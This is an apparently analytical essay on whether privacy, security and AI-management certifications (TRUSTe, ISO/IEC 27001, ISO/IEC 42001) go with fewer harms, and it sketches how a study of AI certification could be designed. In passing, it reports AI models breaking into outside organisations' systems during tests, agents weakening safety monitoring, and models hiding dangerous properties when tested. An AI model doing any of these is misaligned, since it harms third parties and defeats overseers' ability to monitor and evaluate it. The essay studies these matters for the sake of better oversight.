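TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold privacy seals that websites could display next to their registration forms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

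| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, at about 38 in 10,000 compared with 17 in 10,000. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

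He blames lax checks by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The seal was easy to get, and a dishonest site had a lot to gain from looking trustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate, and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because if bad sites are especially keen to apply, they can improve a little and still end up worse than average. His data show which sites had the seal, but not whether certification changed them. The tests also covered things that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as the number of emails a site sends, so a site could keep every promise in its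 privacy policy and still fail. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign that the site was decent, without reading the rules.

Edelman also looked at how TRUSTe's membership changed. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% is probably lower than the earlier 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. He had no test results from the early years, so he assumed the sites hadn't changed. The trend fits his explanation that good early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploited.

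A competing privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the advantage over uncertified ones could be due to chance. Applicants had to join a local bureau and go through a detailed evaluation. The process was slow, and few sites took part. BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants, while the laxer seal continued to operate.

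### Information security: share prices and breaches

The standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Several studies examine how a company's share price changes when the company is certified. They compare the actual price with the price expected from market movements, and treat the difference as investors' reaction to the news.

Studies of how share prices respond to information security certification have produced conflicting results. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that prices fell significantly after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications, nearly all from 2015 to 2018, at companies around the world. They cite a study by Deane and colleagues in which prices rose by an average of 0.72% over two days around 111 announcements in the United States. Malliouris and Simpson also found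 that prices rose after 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a more basic British scheme.

None of this is strong evidence about security. Companies need Cyber Essentials for many British government contracts, so investors may have expected more sales. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors may dislike the continuing costs of ISO/IEC 27001, or suspect that a company seeking a certificate has had a breach it didn't disclose. In the first case, the share price could fall because the company is spending money on protecting its customers.

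Research on actual security incidents has a different problem, because companies often buy protection after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, found that firms in Israel with more security measures also reported more incidents, but this does not mean that the measures caused the incidents.

Gandal and colleagues used a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021, which 2,020 of 2,500 firms answered. To separate cause from effect, they needed an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how many measures a firm has and affects its incidents only through those measures. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive, which came well before the period for which the survey counted incidents. This limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew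 about the directive.

| | Fully implemented the directive | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of security measures (out of 20) | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Firms that had to handle an incident | 42% | 49% |

Dividing the difference in incidents, seven percentage points, by the difference in measures, 1.1, gives a rough estimate of about six points per measure. The full analysis also accounts for how attractive a firm is to attackers. For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services, going from 13 to 18 measures reduced the probability of an incident from 81% to 58%. For the riskiest firms, which also sold online, adopting six basic measures, such as prompt updates and two-factor authentication, reduced it from 80% to 42%.

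These estimates may be too high. A firm that fully implements a directive of more than 140 pages is probably careful in ways that a list of 20 measures doesn't capture, and the method counts the effect of that care as an effect of the measures. The survey also included only attempted attacks that a firm had to handle, so it missed attacks that firms didn't notice.

The survey measured companies' security controls, not whether they were certified. Its results support certification only if certification leads companies to adopt controls they wouldn't have adopted otherwise. There is little direct evidence on whether it does. Gandal and colleagues cite a study by Toftegaard of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security.

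### Which conditions hold for AI

In the favourable American studies of injuries and air pollution, somebody outside the certification business was already counting the bad outcomes. Those counts helped the researchers, and they also help companies, because a manager who sees injuries rise knows that the safety system isn't working. An AI company can count some failures just as easily, such as refunds that its software should have refused. The company with the CV-ranking tool can calculate shortlisting rates for men and women. But no government office collects those rates from every vendor, and violations of dignity are even harder to count.

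Certification is also more likely to reduce harm when the certified company bears some of it. When a worker is hurt, the employer loses working days and may have to pay for treatment and higher insurance premiums, so it has a reason to make its safety system work after the auditor has left. When a CV tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears nearly all the harm, and the vendor may never hear about it. AI failures that hurt the company itself, such as leaks of its own data, are more like workplace injuries.

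ISO 14001 seems to be an exception, since pollution harms a company's neighbours more than the company itself. But Potoski and Prakash measured violations of the law, which regulators can penalise. Where harm falls on outsiders, a certificate probably works best alongside a regulator who can detect and punish it. Few AI companies face such a regulator for most of what their systems do.

Workplace safety problems also have well-known remedies. An auditor who finds an unguarded saw can expect the factory to know how to fix it. Some AI problems have known remedies too, including untested releases, missing logs and badly documented data. For others, such as a language model that invents facts, a company may follow every procedure and still lack a reliable remedy.

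Certification also seems to help more when work is routine. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) found a greater effect on accidents in manufacturing than on construction sites or in offices, according to Madsen and colleagues. Releasing a new version of a CV tool is fairly routine, and software can block untested releases. Developing a new kind of model is less predictable, and a procedure written for the last one may miss the dangers of the next. More encouragingly, Lo and colleagues found that the gains from certification were larger in complex operations. Their measures of complexity included research spending, which is high at most AI developers, but all the companies they studied were manufacturers.

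*Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (Madsen et al., 2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, concludes that success depends on particular combinations of circumstances inside the company. These include managers who prioritise safety and a system that fits the company's other work. An AI company can meet both conditions, but a certificate doesn't guarantee that it does.

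The strictness of the checks is more promising for AI. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 without an outside audit, but to get a certificate, it must have outside auditors interview its staff and examine its records. That makes the certificate much closer to one for OHSAS 18001 than to the TRUSTe seal. But if certifiers become more lenient, any good reputation the certificate earns early on may attract companies that mainly want to benefit from that reputation.

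The Danish results suggest that certification may also make the most difference where the law requires the least. Many AI companies still have no legal duty to assess how their systems affect people, so a voluntary standard could add a good deal. It may add less for recruitment tools in the EU after December 2027, when the law will require their makers to manage those risks.

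## Whether certification goes with safer AI systems

Research on AI certificates has nothing like the American injury records or the Danish accident registers. Nobody seems to have published a study linking ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 7000 or IEEE CertifAIEd to how AI systems behave or how often they cause incidents. The closest substitutes are an opinion survey and a trial audit of an imaginary company. We can also learn a little by comparing the leading AI developers' certificates with what went wrong at those companies in 2026.

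### What researchers have measured so far

The evidence gap extends beyond these three schemes. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched 4,512 records for research on accountability for language models, included 122 studies, and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Technical researchers measure bias and invented facts, but governance researchers, who would be the ones to study certificates, don't measure human oversight or whether people get redress.

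*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, is more positive. It cites two empirical studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, as reporting gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented ISO/IEC 42001. But the logistics study doesn't show that anything improved, and even if an organisation's reputation did improve, that wouldn't mean its AI systems were safer.

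That study is *Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System*, by Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues (2025). They sent an online form to people who work in Brazilian logistics and got 44 replies in six months, nearly two-thirds of them from the state of Pará. Respondents rated 15 possible benefits from 0 to 10 for relevance to efficient logistics under the standard. The researchers gave half the weight to people with more than 20 years' experience. Customer satisfaction, operational efficiency, incentives for innovation, and the company's image and competitive advantage scored highest.

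The researchers took the 15 benefits from the literature, much of which concerns older management standards. They recruited people who worked in logistics, whether or not their employers used ISO/IEC 42001, which the researchers describe as "still a standard under discussion". So the survey measured what 44 people expected from a standard that many of them had probably never used. It's reasonable to ask about expectations when a standard is new, but the answers aren't evidence of what happened after companies implemented it.

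### An audit of a company that doesn't exist

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, ask a more useful question, which is how much an auditor's finding of conformity reveals about the strength of the practice behind it. Their method is for AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and vehicles. They split clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. For each one, an assessor first decides whether the organisation conforms, then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

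- traceability, or whether records link decisions to the people responsible
- operationalisation, or whether staff consistently do what the document describes
- monitoring, or whether anyone checks that it works
- improvement, or whether problems lead to changes
- integration, or whether the practice connects management with the relevant parts of the machine.

A practice counts as "High assurance" if its average score for monitoring, improvement and integration is at least 2.5. Suppose a company has a written procedure for approving new robot software and follows it, but rarely checks whether the approvals catch faulty releases. The company conforms, and its practice might score 3 for both traceability and operationalisation, but only 1 for monitoring, 2 for improvement and 1 for integration. The average of the last three is 1.33, which puts the practice in the lowest category.

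Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots for which they wrote a full set of company documents. Meridian is good at traditional machine safety, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances for its robots. It is worse at managing AI. Nobody monitors how its models perform in service, and the scope of its management system leaves out the communication network that carries the stop messages.

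Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed, but only 49 of those (34.3%) reached High assurance. The assessor also found eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement.

Meridian failed its audit, so these figures, including the 89.9%, don't show that certified companies are mostly weak. A certification body would have refused Meridian a certificate until it corrected the seven major nonconformities. The 94 practices that conformed without reaching High assurance are more worrying, because Meridian could leave them unchanged and still get its certificate later.

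The 34.3% also depends on the cutoff Surve and colleagues chose. Scores are whole numbers, so an average of 2.5 across three dimensions requires at least 8 points out of 12. At 7 points, the share rises to 44.1%, and at 9 it falls to 22.4%. Averaging all five dimensions gives 46.2%, the highest of the versions they tried. Most conforming practices fell short in every version, so that result holds across these scoring choices. But 127 of the 159 questions concern the company's governance, and a good AI policy might score low on integration with the machine.

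The larger problem is that the same team invented the company, wrote its documents, chose the scoring rules and assessed the evidence. Their finding that Meridian's monitoring was weak reflects how they designed the company. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the percentages describe only their test case. The exercise shows that an assessor can separate conformity from strength of practice, and that the two can differ a lot. It can't show how much they differ at real companies, and since Meridian's robots don't exist, they have no accident record.

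### The Cruise crash

Surve and colleagues discuss a real accident involving Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was complete. Investigators later found faults in how the company communicated about and reported the crash.

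Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of their 159 questions from the public record. They recorded 50 nonconformities and one case of conformity, as one would expect from documents written to explain a failure. One major nonconformity concerned the company's disclosures, and another concerned the driving software that made the vehicle pull over. An ordinary audit would grade both as major and list them by clause number. The new method also assigns the first to management and the second to the people responsible for the driving software, with a different remedy for each.

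That might help a company decide what to fix first. But investigators had already identified these faults, and Surve and colleagues worked from the same documents, so their analysis isn't evidence that an audit would have prevented the crash. The Cruise case also provides no evidence about certified companies, because nobody could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate until ISO and IEC published the standard two months after the crash.

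A proper test would apply the 159 questions to perhaps a hundred real companies and count their accidents over the next few years. If companies with low scores had more accidents, that would be evidence that the scores reflect safety. Surve and colleagues recommend part of this, including several assessors per company and a comparison with independent technical tests.

### Which leading developers have a certificate

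Several of the best-known AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Their own pages give these details:

| Company | Date of announcement | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Listed for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Consumer and business AI products and models |

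Anthropic (2025) named Schellman as its certifier but named no products, and it referred readers to its online trust centre for the certificate. The list of products comes from a help page where Anthropic gives the credentials for its commercial services and directs users of its consumer products elsewhere.

Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists products that customers can buy or use as the scope of its certificate. It does not specify whether the certificate also covers the training and testing of the underlying Gemini models, where many unexpected dangers would appear.

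OpenAI gives the broadest description. Its *Security & privacy* says that its AI management system covers models as well as products, and displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". But *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July showing which products each framework covers, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can check in the table whether the information security certificate covers Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, but not whether the AI certificate does.

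Other certificates are narrower. IBM's applies to its Granite language models, and the one AWS obtained in 2024 listed four services. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, says Microsoft is certified too and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". She also warns that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

The companies are less careful about what they claim. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) tells customers that the certificate gives them further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". Google Cloud's page on the standard says that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls, so it is unclear which safety standard the services are supposed to have met. Certifiers tend to be more cautious.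 On a certificate for Google's business continuity system, issued under a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint (2025) disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation.

### Certified companies and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, all three companies in the table disclosed or confirmed serious misbehaviour by their models. Models at Anthropic and Google got into the systems of real outside organisations during tests. OpenAI published a series of cases of misbehaviour by its agents, some of which involved weakening its safety monitoring.

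Anthropic and Google had announced their certificates more than a year before the incidents. OpenAI gives no date for its certificate, so it may not have come before them. The Anthropic and Google cases are enough to rule out the strongest possible claim for ISO/IEC 42001, that a certified company won't have serious incidents.

Incidents at all three certified developers don't show that certification has no effect. Suppose a leading developer has a 90% chance of a serious incident in a given year without a certificate and a 70% chance with one, which would be a valuable improvement. The chance that all three certified developers have an incident would still be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, compared with 73% if certification did nothing. Incidents at all three are therefore only about twice as likely if certification is useless as they are if it helps a good deal. These probabilities are invented,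 but with only three companies, the evidence would be weak under any plausible numbers.

There are also hardly any comparable companies without a certificate. Most of the U.S. companies that build the most capable models seem to have one, and their models are the most able to break into computer systems. A small uncertified firm that makes produce-sorting software will have fewer such incidents for reasons unrelated to ISO certification.

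Differences in disclosure distort incident counts further. Suppose one developer has ten incidents, discovers eight and publishes all eight, while another has twenty, discovers five and publishes one. The first looks eight times worse, although it has half as many incidents and much better monitoring. As with workplace injuries, certification could also raise the count by improving the records, but employers at least have to report injuries to a government office under common rules.

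A certificate may cover only the products a company sells to customers. In that case, if a model breaks into another company's system during an internal test, the incident is little evidence of whether the certified part of the company works. Outsiders can't tell from the companies' public descriptions which incidents fell within a certificate's scope.

Management systems may still handle some of these failures well. If somebody accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, requiring a second person to confirm that the environment is isolated before every test could prevent the next accident. But checking network settings will not change the model's tendency to break into whatever it finds on the internet.

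### A study that could answer the question

The study would need four things, and most of them don't exist yet.

The most basic is a public register that gives each certificate's scope, the date the company first obtained it, and any suspension or withdrawal. Existing registers are a poor substitute. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives 21 October 2025 as the date its ISO/IEC 42001 entry was "created or renewed", but Anthropic had announced its certificate nine months earlier. A researcher who took the registry date as the start of certification would count those nine months as uncertified.

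Researchers also need incident reports from every firm, certified or not, using one definition of a serious incident. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough, for the reasons above. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't help with the definition because, as *CORTEX* points out, it doesn't classify AI failures. Legislators could define the term and require reporting, preferably with a penalty for firms that don't report. Even then, certified firms might detect more of their incidents, so researchers should give extra weight to those that outsiders would notice anyway, such as a break-in at another company.

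Next, an independent laboratory would run the same behavioural tests on every firm's systems before and after certification. The first round has to come before firms start preparing for the audit, because they may improve while they prepare, as the Danish workplaces possibly did.

Finally, researchers need firms to be certified at different times. If some firms get their certificates in 2027 and others in 2029, researchers can use the later group as a comparison during 2028. All of these firms wanted a certificate, which removes one important difference between certified and uncertified companies. But the best-prepared firms will tend to go first, so it would be better to choose the order at random. A government could offer to pay for small firms' audits, announce that it can fund only half of them in the first year, and draw names. No firm would lose anything it would otherwise have had,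 and the result would be close to a randomized experiment.

### How many firms it would take

Suppose that 10% of uncertified firms have a serious incident in a year and that certification reduces this to 8%. That is a fall of a fifth, the same proportion as the estimated effect of OHSAS 18001 on injuries in American workplaces. The usual formula for the number of firms in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

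where p₁ is the share of uncertified firms with an incident and p₂ the share of certified ones. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means that if certification did nothing, the study would wrongly report an effect one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

With these figures, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636, and the squared difference is 0.02² = 0.0004. The result is about 3,200 firms per group, or 6,400 in total. On average, 320 of the uncertified firms and 256 of the certified ones would have an incident.

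A smaller study would probably find no effect even if certification worked. With 300 firms per group, researchers would expect 30 incidents among uncertified firms and 24 among certified ones, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. Such a study would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect, and a failure to detect it could be misreported as evidence that certification makes no difference.

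The number of firms depends heavily on how common incidents are and how much certification helps:

| Firms with an incident, without and with certification | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 10% and 8% | About 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | About 13,500 |
| 1% and 0.8% | About 35,000 |

The second and last rows both describe a reduction of a fifth, but when incidents are ten times rarer, the study needs about eleven times as many firms. Following the same firms for several years would help, but less than one might hope, because a firm that is careless this year is likely to be careless next year too. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which is too few for any study of incident rates to work. We will probably learn more about them from reports by assessors who have access to those companies.

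### Why repeated tests need fewer firms

An incident count gives little information because it produces only one yes or no per firm per year, usually no. A behavioural test can put a firm's system through a thousand tasks in a week and measure its failure rate, so it can show an improvement from 10% to 8% even if the firm never had an incident.

Testing each firm twice also helps, because a difference-in-differences comparison removes much of the variation between firms that is unrelated to certification.

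Some invented figures show how much this saves. Suppose that the laboratory gives AI agents 1,000 tasks in which they could do something unauthorised, and that failure rates vary between firms with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If researchers tested everyone once, after certification, they would need about 250 firms per group to detect an average difference of 2 points. Now suppose they test each firm before and after, and the changes vary with a standard deviation of only 4 points. The formula for averages is

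n = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

which gives 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 4, or about 63 firms per group. A government could run a lottery for 126 firms. It could hardly run one for 6,400.

Measuring test failures takes fewer firms or years than measuring incidents, but it doesn't show how many incidents are prevented. A 2-point fall in the failure rate might prevent many incidents or none. Researchers would have to check separately whether firms with high failure rates later have more incidents, and that would again take many firms or many years.

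Models that detect when they are being tested are a problem for this study too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, points out that a model that hides a dangerous property produces the same test record as one that never had it. If certified companies became better at training models to look good in tests, that would count as success in the study. The laboratory should therefore keep its tasks secret and replace them with equally difficult ones in the second round.

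Another difficulty is that many firms build on the same few models. If 40 of the 63 certified firms use one supplier's model and the supplier improves it between the two rounds, all 40 will improve together, and the study will have much less independent evidence than if each firm used a different model. Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing lots separately among each supplier's customers. They would then compare certified and uncertified firms that use the same model, which is also the comparison a buyer would want.
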